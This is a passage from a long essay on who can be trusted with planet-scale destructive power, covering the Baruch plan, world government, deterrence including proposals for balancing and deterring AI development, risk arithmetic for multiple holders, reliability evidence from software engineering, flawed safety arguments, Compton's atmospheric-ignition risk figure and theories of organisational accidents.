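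The order of the steps was a bigger problem. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States would keep its bombs until the whole system was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their uranium and of their research. Under the plan, they would have to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

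Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control. Each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Gromyko later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs.

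At the end of December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

Documents from Stalin's files make the Soviet position look a little more flexible than it did at the time. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But the historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doesn't take this as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement, since Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his either.

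### What might have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. Better negotiators would probably not have prevented it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and many American officials expected to keep their lead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if history had gone very differently:

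- The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position in the world, perhaps under new leaders if Stalin had died in 1945.
- The two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They might have been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders might have been far more worried about a long arms race.
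- The United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats.

The last of these would have produced a single holder by force, which joint ownership was supposed to prevent. The point about equality is the most useful for later cases. A country that is ahead loses its lead by sharing, while its rival fears that inspection will keep it behind. Joint ownership should therefore be easiest to agree on before anyone has the capability, as with mirror bacteria today, or once the rivals are about level. This fits what both governments did, but one failed negotiation can't prove it, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

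### A government with no outside

The Atomic Development Authority would have been something like a world government, but only for uranium and thorium. Some people think the world needs a government with much broader powers.

Their argument usually starts from Thomas Hobbes, who held that people with no common power above them can't rely on one another's promises. They may cooperate and form alliances, but each has to prepare for betrayal, and the preparations frighten everyone else. Hobbes concluded that they would do better to accept a sovereign who can enforce the peace. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022) applies this reasoning to states. Hobbes cared about the safety of individuals, so if states cannot keep their people safe from other states, his reasons for having a state are also reasons for having a larger one. The paper's examples are Russia's invasion of Ukraine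 and climate change.

Hobbes didn't go this far. He thought hostility between states was more bearable than hostility between individuals, because people could still work and trade behind their own borders. He also thought individuals were dangerously equal, since even the weakest could kill the strongest by trickery or with help. That was much less true of states in his day. Now a small country with a few dozen nuclear warheads can destroy the cities of a large one, and borders offer little protection. This is a good reason to think Hobbes's argument extends further than he took it.

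The classic objection to a world state comes from Immanuel Kant, who preferred a voluntary federation of republics with no power to coerce its members. He warned that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, leading to "a soulless despotism" that finally decays into anarchy. Scholars disagree about what he meant. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only a world state created by violence, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* replies that a violent beginning wouldn't by itself make a state despotic, since Kant accepted that most states began that way.

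The worry is serious on either reading. Every tyranny so far has existed alongside countries it did not control. People fled Nazi Germany and foreign armies defeated it, and many East Germans turned against their government partly because they could see how people lived in the West. Subjects of a world tyranny would have nowhere to flee and nobody to rescue them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* adds an objection that goes back to Rousseau, that creating a world government might do more harm than the government could ever make up for. Even philosophers who believe in strong duties across borders, such as Jürgen Habermas and Martha Nussbaum, reject a world state, according to IAI's *The controversial case for a world government*.

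Defenders of world government can answer that it could be federal, with courts, elections and a short list of powers. This would help, but a government able to disarm a nuclear state against its will has to be stronger than that state, and its members may then be unable to keep it within its listed powers. Bostrom's case for global governance, which relies on surveillance, has the same weakness.

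Joint ownership of one scarce material is much easier to defend than a world state, because a body that owned only uranium mines and nuclear plants couldn't use them to censor newspapers. But this approach works only for capabilities that depend on such a material. It could cover nuclear weapons and perhaps advanced AI, which may depend on its chips in a similar way, but not dangerous pathogens.

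### Restraint without a ruler

Kant, in *Perpetual Peace*, expected peace to come from the balance of powers "through their most vigorous competition", and not from weakening them all under one despot. The political scientist Daniel Deudney developed a fuller theory of this kind in *Bounding Power* (2007). He calls it republican security theory because he takes it from a long line of writers on republics, including the founders of the United States. The argument goes roughly like this:

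1. People need protection from violence, and it can come from two directions. In an anarchy, nobody stops equals from attacking one another. In a hierarchy, nobody stops the ruler from attacking the ruled.
2. How much anarchy people can survive depends on how easily they can destroy one another, and so on weapons and distance.
3. Nuclear weapons put the whole planet within range, so separate states with nothing to restrain them are no longer safe.
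4. A world state would remove the anarchy by creating a hierarchy, which is also unsafe.
5. States should therefore bind one another, under arrangements that let each restrain the rest and let none command.

Deudney's main example is the American union between 1787 and the Civil War. The states kept their own militias but gave up fighting one another, and the central government had a small army and divided powers. For nuclear weapons, he favours arms control deep enough to stop any government from using them quickly. He thinks this would also protect people from their own rulers, since a weapon that one leader can launch in minutes makes even a republic more despotic. Scarry would agree with much of this.

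The theory avoids the worst of both anarchy and world government, and it comes closest to the shared control that Pettit asks for. But the American example ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people and left the central government much stronger. The founding states also had similar political systems, whereas Russia or China might see a republican order for the whole world as American rule under another name. People who favour a full world state press this objection hard. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reacted in this way in 1946, when he condemned the Baruch plan as a device for keeping the American nuclear monopoly.

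However, hostile governments can restrain each other without sharing an ideology. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left most of their cities open to attack. Each wanted the other to feel sure of its own ability to retaliate. By then their nuclear forces were roughly equal, unlike in 1946.

### Deterrence and a balance in AI

Nuclear deterrence is the balance the world has now. It lets rival states check wicked leaders whose own cabinets and courts are too weak to stop them. Nuclear states have fought each other since 1945, as India and Pakistan did in 1999, but only on a limited scale, which is decent evidence that deterrence works against deliberate large attacks.

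Deterrence does little to prevent accidents, and keeping forces ready to retaliate makes false alarms more dangerous. Deterrence also works badly against an attacker who can stay hidden or doesn't mind dying, so it would be a poor defence against someone releasing a pathogen. And it protects people by threatening to kill other people, most of whom have no say in what their governments do.

Some writers want a similar balance for AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties within and between countries. Lilienthal's consultants had much the same idea about nuclear plants. Spreading AI in this way would make it harder for one company or government to seize everything. But a balance among democracies leaves out China,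 whose leaders would probably see the group as a single rival.

Speed is a further difficulty. According to the paper, AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would amount to five years of ordinary progress, so countries that were nearly equal in the spring could be far apart by the autumn.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more direct form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. The threat could restrain a state that knows its rivals are watching, but the rivals must recognise the attempt in time, and a breakthrough inside a company is much harder to detect than a nuclear test.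 A government might also attack because it wrongly believed a rival had made such a breakthrough.

A deeper flaw in the comparison with nuclear weapons, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, is that a country gains little from more of them once it can reliably retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A country with 500 warheads that would survive an attack can tolerate a rival with 1,000, but it may not be safe with the second-best AI. A balance in AI would therefore need constant work to maintain.

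### Nine holders for a century

Balance also creates more chances of a mistake because it requires more holders, as with Torres's 500 buttons. Suppose every holder has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophic failure. Over a century, a single holder's risk is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. With nine independent holders, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons, the risk of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^900, or about 59 percent.

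The second figure depends on the holders being independent and having no effect on one another. Changing either assumption changes the result a good deal:

| Assumption about the holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a century |
|---|---|
| One holder | 9.5% |
| Nine, fully independent | 59% |
| Nine, with half of each one's risk coming from causes that strike all of them together | 39% |
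| Nine, each with half the risk because the others restrain it | 36% |
| Nine, independent, with each pair adding a 0.01% yearly risk of a war by mistake | 72% |

If every failure had a shared cause, such as the same faulty software, nine holders would fail no more often than one, but all nine would fail at once. Having several holders can also create dangers that a single holder would not face. For example, any two could misread each other's intentions. Nine holders make 36 pairs, so even a very small risk for each pair adds up.

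Restraint has to be very strong to offset the risk added by having more holders. Nine holders are as safe as one only if each poses about a ninth of the risk it would pose alone. With two holders, each would have to pose only half. The balance between the two Cold War superpowers was therefore much easier to defend on these grounds than a balance among nine states, and having thousands of holders would be unacceptable unless the capability were far less dangerous.

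This doesn't settle the matter in favour of a single holder. The 0.1 percent covers failures that could happen to anyone, but a single holder might also turn on everyone else because nobody could stop it. If that danger were about 0.8 percent a year, the single holder would be as dangerous as nine independent ones. Someone who thinks power strongly corrupts could easily believe it is that high. The calculation also assumes that any failure would be a catastrophe for the whole planet. An escaped pathogen could be, but an accident with one small nuclear arsenal might kill millions and leave most of humanity unharmed.

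### The most mistaken optimist decides

Several holders can cause a disaster even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose nine governments can each start an irreversible project to cool the climate, and each honestly tries to judge whether it would do more good than harm. If the project is harmful, most of them will probably see that. But it takes only one mistaken government to start it, and that will be the one that most overestimates the benefits.

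If each of nine governments has a 10 percent chance of making this mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61 percent. If they had to decide by majority vote, at least five would have to be wrong, and the chance of going ahead by mistake would fall below one in a thousand.

In 1939, Leo Szilard persuaded several physicists in the United States to hold back their results on nuclear chain reactions, for fear that Germany would use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its own. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg had written to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive. Joliot-Curie had ordinary scientific reasons for publishing and wasn't reckless or malicious, but his decision made everyone else's restraint nearly useless.

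Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people who could each act alone should act more as the group would. They could discuss the decision and vote on it. Where that isn't possible, someone who is about to act alone should ask why nobody else has done so, and treat the others' restraint as evidence that acting would be a mistake. This is good advice, but the most confident optimist is the person least likely to take it.

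Giving every government a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of nine governments has a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing a project that would do good, at least one will block it about 61 percent of the time. A veto makes sense for decisions like a nuclear first strike, where a mistaken refusal is usually much less harmful than a mistaken attack. It makes less sense for stopping a country that has seized a plutonium plant, as Baruch complained. A majority vote protects fairly well against both kinds of mistake, but only if the losers can't go ahead anyway. Nine governments that each keep their own arsenal can ignore any vote. Under joint ownership, a government would first have to seize a plant and then spend months building a bomb while the others watched.

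## How reliable a holder would have to be, and whether that can be shown

### A banker's rule for trust

Dividing power or owning it jointly changes how many people have to fail before a catastrophe, but somebody still has to be reliable enough. The sociologist James Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, gave a rule for how reliable they have to be. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner called a London banker on a Friday afternoon because a shipyard in Amsterdam wouldn't release his ship without £200,000. The banker arranged the payment within minutes, with no contract. The banker stood to gain some interest and future business, and to lose £200,000 if the shipowner didn't repay him.

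Coleman treats this as a bet. Let *p* be the chance that the other person behaves well, *G* the gain if they do and *L* the loss if they don't. Trusting them is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*

This is the same as *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*). If the banker expected to make £2,000, *L*/*G* would be 100, and he should lend only if he was more than about 99 percent sure the shipowner would pay.

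Suppose a failure by the holder of planet-scale power would do a million times as much harm as good conduct would do good. Then *p* must exceed the trust threshold of 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 0.999999, so the chance of failure must be below about one in a million. If the holder is trusted for a century, the chance of failure in any one year has to stay below about one in a hundred million.

The ratio of a million is only an example. Someone who thinks nuclear deterrence has prevented a third world war will put *G* much higher, and if that lowered the ratio to a thousand, the threshold would fall to 99.9 percent.

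The rule also makes a more important assumption, that refusing is safe. The banker could turn the shipowner down and lose only some business. But if a careful holder's refusal lets a reckless one take the power, refusing carries its own risk, *r*. The threshold then becomes (1 − *r*)*L*/(*L* + *G*). If *r* is only 1 percent, the threshold falls from 99.9999 percent to about 99 percent. Most of the disagreement between Amodei and people who want nobody to build superintelligence could be described as a disagreement about *r*. For mirror bacteria, *r* is probably close to zero as long as nobody else is trying to make them, so the strict threshold applies.

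Coleman was also describing people who choose to trust. A nuclear arsenal endangers billions of people who never made that choice, so even a holder that passes the test has shown only that trusting it would be reasonable.

### When the loss has no limit

Treating extinction as an unlimited loss doesn't prove that only a perfect holder qualifies, even though it raises *L*/(*L* + *G*) to 1. Refusing to give anyone the power also leaves some small chance of extinction, and any chance of an unlimited loss makes the expected loss unlimited. A holder with a one in ten chance of destroying humanity would then come out no worse than one with a one in a trillion chance, or than having no holder at all.

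A more careful approach treats the loss as finite but very large. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which he read as forbidding a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. He argued that, for consistency, the yearly risk of killing all six billion people then alive should be well below 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. He then lowered the limit to 10⁻²² by counting future people as well, assuming ten billion alive at a time for the billion years that Earth has left.

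Some people object to calculating such figures by multiplying a tiny probability by the world's population. Kent quotes Alvaro de Rújula, who led a panel on whether a particle collider might destroy the planet, as calling this "absurd". The panel had shown that the risk was below two in a hundred million over ten years, which allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent replies persuasively that nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

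The mathematician Olle Häggström made a more troubling objection in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). In his example, the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of succeeding. A president who counted all possible future lives could conclude that it was worth killing everyone in Germany to stop him. This horrible conclusion depends on counting future lives. If the president counted only the eight billion people now alive, a one in a million chance of extinction would amount to 8,000 expected deaths, which wouldn't justify killing 80 million people. Kent admits that counting future lives is controversial, partly because it's hard to say who suffers the loss if those people never exist.

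Averages are also a better guide for people who bet often. A banker makes hundreds of loans, and the good ones pay for the bad, but humanity couldn't make up for its extinction with better results later. It isn't obvious whether this should make us more or less willing to accept a small risk of extinction. One person might ignore very small chances altogether, while another might refuse to gamble with something irreplaceable at almost any odds.

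Philosophers call a related worry Pascal's mugging. If a big enough disaster is worth preventing however unlikely it is, anyone can forbid anything by describing one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This is a fair reply about AI, but it doesn't help when the probability really is one in a trillion.

A milder standard compares new risks with existing natural ones. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres wide, big enough to threaten human survival, hits Earth about once in a hundred million years. Someone could reasonably tolerate an artificial risk smaller than that and think 10⁻²² absurdly strict. But Coleman's rule required the same limit, one in a hundred million a year, in the example above, and it is hard to see how a holder could show that it meets even that limit.

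### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

The obvious evidence is a long record without failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much such a record is worth. They were thinking of computers that fly aircraft, which must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Their argument goes like this:

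1. Failures come at random at some constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of getting through a further time *t* without one is e^(−λ*t*).
2. Before seeing any evidence, treat every possible value of λ as equally likely.
3. After a time *t*₀ without failure, high values of λ have become improbable. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of λ is now *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀).
4. Average the chance in step 1 over this distribution. The result is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

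So a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, 81 years ago. By this formula, the chance that nobody will use one in the next 100 years is 81/181, or about 45 percent. To be 99 percent confident of that, we would need a record of 9,900 years without nuclear use. To be 99.9999 percent confident, we would need about a hundred million years.

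These numbers are an illustration, and 45 percent is not a forecast. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call their starting point, that all rates are equally likely, rather unrealistic. It gives a rate of one nuclear war an hour as much weight as a rate of one a century, which nobody believed in 1945.

We can represent other starting beliefs by adding *b* imaginary clean years to the start of the record. The chance that the next century will be clean is then (*b* + 81)/(*b* + 181).

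| Imagined clean years before 1945 | Chance of a clean century, as judged in 1945 | Chance of a clean century, as judged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45% |
| 20 | 17% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99% |

The record should make a pessimist much more confident but makes almost no difference to an optimist, and nobody ends up 99 percent confident without having started that way. Littlewood and Strigini found the same with software. After a thousand hours of testing, an engineer could believe that a program would probably run for a million hours only if the engineer had more or less believed it beforehand.

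The point doesn't depend on anyone's starting beliefs, either. If the yearly risk of nuclear use were one in ten, the chance of going 81 years without it would be about 0.02 percent, so we can be fairly sure the risk isn't that high. That chance would be 92 percent if the yearly risk were one in a thousand, and 99.99 percent if it were one in a million. These chances are close, so the 81-year record can hardly help us choose between the two risks.

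The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, since the danger was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in 1995. The number of nuclear states has also grown. Nuclear states have held the weapons for roughly 500 state-years in total, and the current nine would add 900 over the next century. If the risk grows with the number of holders, the chance of a clean century falls to 500/1,400, or about 36 percent. Better locks and smaller arsenals, however, reduce the risk.

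The formula also leaves out near misses. False alarms might show that the risk was high and we were lucky, or that the safeguards worked, and people who agree on the facts still disagree about which. Finally, a single nuclear attack might fall far short of planet-scale harm, so even if the 55 percent estimate for nuclear use were reliable, the chance of global catastrophe would be lower.

Lorenzo Strigini (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) returned to such objections in a mailing-list discussion of driverless cars. He agreed that the assumption of constancy is normally wrong, but still thought the calculation useful because it checks whether the evidence would support a claim even under the best conditions. If 81 years couldn't establish a one-in-a-million risk in an unchanging world, they can't do so in ours. He also repeated that how confident someone should be after a safe record depends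 heavily on how confident they were before it.

Even for cars, the testing takes a long time. In a talk, Strigini (2021) cited a calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute. To be 95 percent confident that a car kills at most about one person per hundred million miles, a company would have to drive it for 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars, running day and night, twelve and a half years. The company can test many cars at once and continue after a crash. A nuclear-armed government can't be tested that way, because there is only one planet and a single failure could devastate it.

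### Other grounds for confidence

If we can't get enough confidence from a holder's record, it has to come from knowing how the holder works. Engineers trust a new bridge before anybody has driven over it because they understand steel and have made the bridge stronger than it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the main methods for gaining this kind of confidence in software and found that each one helps, but not nearly enough.

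One method is to judge a system by the record of the process that produced it. If a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Thirteen American presidents since Truman have had sole authority over nuclear weapons without using them. If we treat elections as the process, the next new president has a 14/15 chance, or about 93 percent, of doing the same. This estimate is crude, since presidents differ and serve for different lengths of time, but no plausible refinement would raise it to 99.9999 percent.

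*Simple design* makes mistakes easier to find, but a system can only be as simple as its job allows. Before trusting a design because it looks simple, engineers would also want statistics on many similar designs, which brings back the problem of small numbers. A coded lock on a warhead is simple enough to inspect thoroughly, but the government that keeps the code is too complex for that.

Littlewood and Strigini had two objections to using *mathematical proof* instead of statistics. Proofs can contain errors, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the system itself. The first objection has weakened since 1993. In 2009 researchers in Australia published a computer-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, did what its specification required. The second objection still holds, and it's stronger for people than for programs,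 because there is no formal description of a president.

Makers of conventional machines have often built up trust by taking *small steps from a trusted system*. They change one part, run the new version long enough to collect a convincing record and then change another. But strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that can't take it. Some large programs eventually reach a point where a repair is as likely to make things worse as better. The method also needs time between steps. The American nuclear arsenal grew from a handful of bombs to more than 20,000 in about fifteen years, which left little time to learn from each stage.

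Small steps are also less informative when a holder's power keeps growing, because that growth changes the conditions the holder acts under. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment can't be used to predict its reliability in another. Similarly, a government's good behavior while its rivals can retaliate doesn't show how it would behave if they couldn't.

A simple system with a good record and a careful maker deserves more confidence than one with only a good record, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain from combining such evidence to be modest. In later work on driverless cars, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues call it an open question how to combine test results with other evidence in a statistically principled way.

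Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion was to avoid needing such reliable systems. British guidelines for nuclear power stations told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. A station that needed more safety than that also had to have a separate protection system. In Coleman's terms, this reduces *L*, because one failure no longer causes the whole loss. A government could similarly cut its arsenal to a size that couldn't destroy civilisation, and it would then not have to prove itself nearly as reliable.

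### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a government skips the record and presents a calculation instead. Its experts have studied the locks, the screening and the chain of command, and they put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should simply accept that number. The experts have calculated the chance of catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the real chance is

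P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the argument looks excellent and has only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also only one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the experts' figure, so the first term hardly matters.

Assuming that experts are wrong only one time in 1,000 is generous to them. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and papers are retracted only for the worst errors. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 or 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

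The paper sorts errors into three kinds. A calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model can leave something out, as it did before the Castle Bravo test. A theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay. A safety argument for American missiles could have failed because its model left something out. If Blair was right that their codes were all zeros, any calculation that treated the codes as secret was worthless, even if its arithmetic was correct.

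Strigini makes the same point about aircraft in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025). He imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of one in ten million per flight, while the other 10 percent turn out to have a risk of one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10 percent.

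He also suggests a remedy, a backup claim that holds even if the main one fails. If engineers could be sure that a flawed model would still crash no more than once in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would drop to about one in 100,000. Safe flights without surprises would then lower it further. For a nuclear arsenal, a backup claim might be that even a mad president could launch only a few weapons. That assurance would be far more valuable than a slightly more precise estimate of the president's sanity.

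Ord and colleagues tested their argument on the collider that worried Kent, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared it could create a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. One influential study put the risk below two in a billion a year, using about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the study had a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years.

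They also repaired the gap, and their corrected limit was below one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion was more than safe enough even though the original argument was flawed. This shows where Ord and colleagues are most open to challenge. Their reasoning depends on P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and they admit that we have very little idea what it is. A bridge usually stands even if the proof that it will stand is flawed. If the risk is one in a billion whether or not the argument is sound, the total risk is also one in a billion.

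One could also object that a flaw might just as easily mean the danger is smaller than estimated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already one in a billion, the true risk can be much higher but hardly any lower. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. That answer doesn't extend to nuclear weapons, because everyone can describe a way that things could go wrong with them.

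Having several independent arguments reduces the problem. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, gave three reasons not to fear that it would make a black hole that swallowed Earth. Black holes that small should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar ones that got stuck in Earth, which has survived. If they were somehow stable and neutral, either they would take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

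If each reason had a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. That is much lower than 1 percent, but far higher than the 10⁻⁴⁰ that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, mentioned in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that when an estimated probability is this small, the chance that the estimate is wrong is much larger.

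### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Part of the collider's safety case was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years and Earth is still here. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom argue that this record of survival can't be read in the ordinary way, because everyone who looks back will find that their planet survived, whether survival was likely or a fluke.

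*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show how people could become overconfident by judging a risk from their own history. If each of a thousand planets has a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone nine times out of ten, about 500 will avoid it and about 50 will survive it. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 9 percent, will find the catastrophe in their past, though it struck half the planets.

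The effect shrinks quickly as survivors become more likely. If the catastrophe kills everyone only one time in ten, 450 of 950 surviving populations will have it in their past, or 47 percent, which is close to the true 50 percent. A nuclear war would probably leave many people alive to record it, so the effect barely distorts the 81-year record. It would matter much more for a capability that would kill everyone.

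Critics of the effect can appeal to a story by the philosopher John Leslie, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen and they all miss. The prisoner has excellent reason to think they missed on purpose, even though he wouldn't be alive to wonder about it if they hadn't missed. Similarly, someone alive in 1945 would have agreed that a safe world was more likely than a dangerous one to reach 2026, and living to 2026 gives that person no reason to change their mind.

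The critics seem right about a record that began while the observer was already alive. It's less clear whether they're right about the billions of years before there were people, because no one was around beforehand to make the prediction. Philosophers still disagree about whether our existence is evidence that the world was safe for us.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the dispute by using the date of Earth's formation, which survival doesn't select for in the same way. Planets have been forming for most of the universe's history. If cosmic disasters often destroyed them, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the disasters had time to strike. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. There is no comparable evidence about governments with nuclear weapons.

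### Three in a million

A holder is supposed to have once set a numerical limit on the risk of destroying the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, suggested that the heat of an explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere alight. Oppenheimer was worried enough to go to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to the interview, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was "slightly less", so the work continued.

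In Coleman's terms, the limit means Compton thought destroying the world would be at most about 330,000 times as bad as building the bomb would be good. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so he would have accepted up to about 7,000 expected deaths. That might be defensible if the alternative was Hitler having the only bomb, but Buck also reports him saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

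However, the story may not be true. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton (Horgan, 2015, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Bethe had checked Teller's idea himself and found it incredibly unlikely, and later calculations convinced him that it was impossible. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's quotations in the article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

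Kent also looked into the figure. The official study of the problem contains no probability and nothing from which Compton could have derived one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Still, Compton apparently never corrected an article that described him accepting a risk to everyone's life, so Kent infers that he probably did give the figure. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the figure caused little controversy until 1975, after Compton had died.

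Bethe may have made the matter sound more settled than it was in 1945. According to Physics Today, nobody had measured before the first test how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists couldn't strictly call ignition impossible. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the question and was playing down how much it had worried people. A 1946 study found that burning air would always lose more energy than it produced, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature. Its authors found this a little uncomfortable, although no bomb they had in mind could reach that temperature.

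In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the atmospheric ignition calculation from first principles. They improved the method and reached the same answer. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of independent check, and it could succeed here because nitrogen behaves the same way every time. PC Gamer reported that Tegmark has since asked AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligence. The companies have no comparable physics to base the calculation on, so the answer would mostly reflect the judgement of whoever did it.

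Kent's main complaint was about who makes such decisions. Compton set his own limit, if he had one, and the physicists at Brookhaven called their collider safe without comparing the risk with any agreed standard. Kent wants the acceptable risk settled well before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment. Otherwise the people who want to go ahead can see the risk estimate first and then decide that it's low enough.

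## How organisations have handled systems in which one failure could be catastrophic

Even if neither a clean record nor a calculation can prove that a holder of such power is reliable enough, outsiders can still look at how it runs its daily work. Sociologists began to study this closely after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. They have disagreed ever since about whether good management can keep a dangerous system safe.

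### Two theories of accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, began with the accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do. None of these faults was unusual, but together they wrecked the reactor.

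Perrow's *normal accident theory* attributes serious accidents to two features of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, not because they are common.

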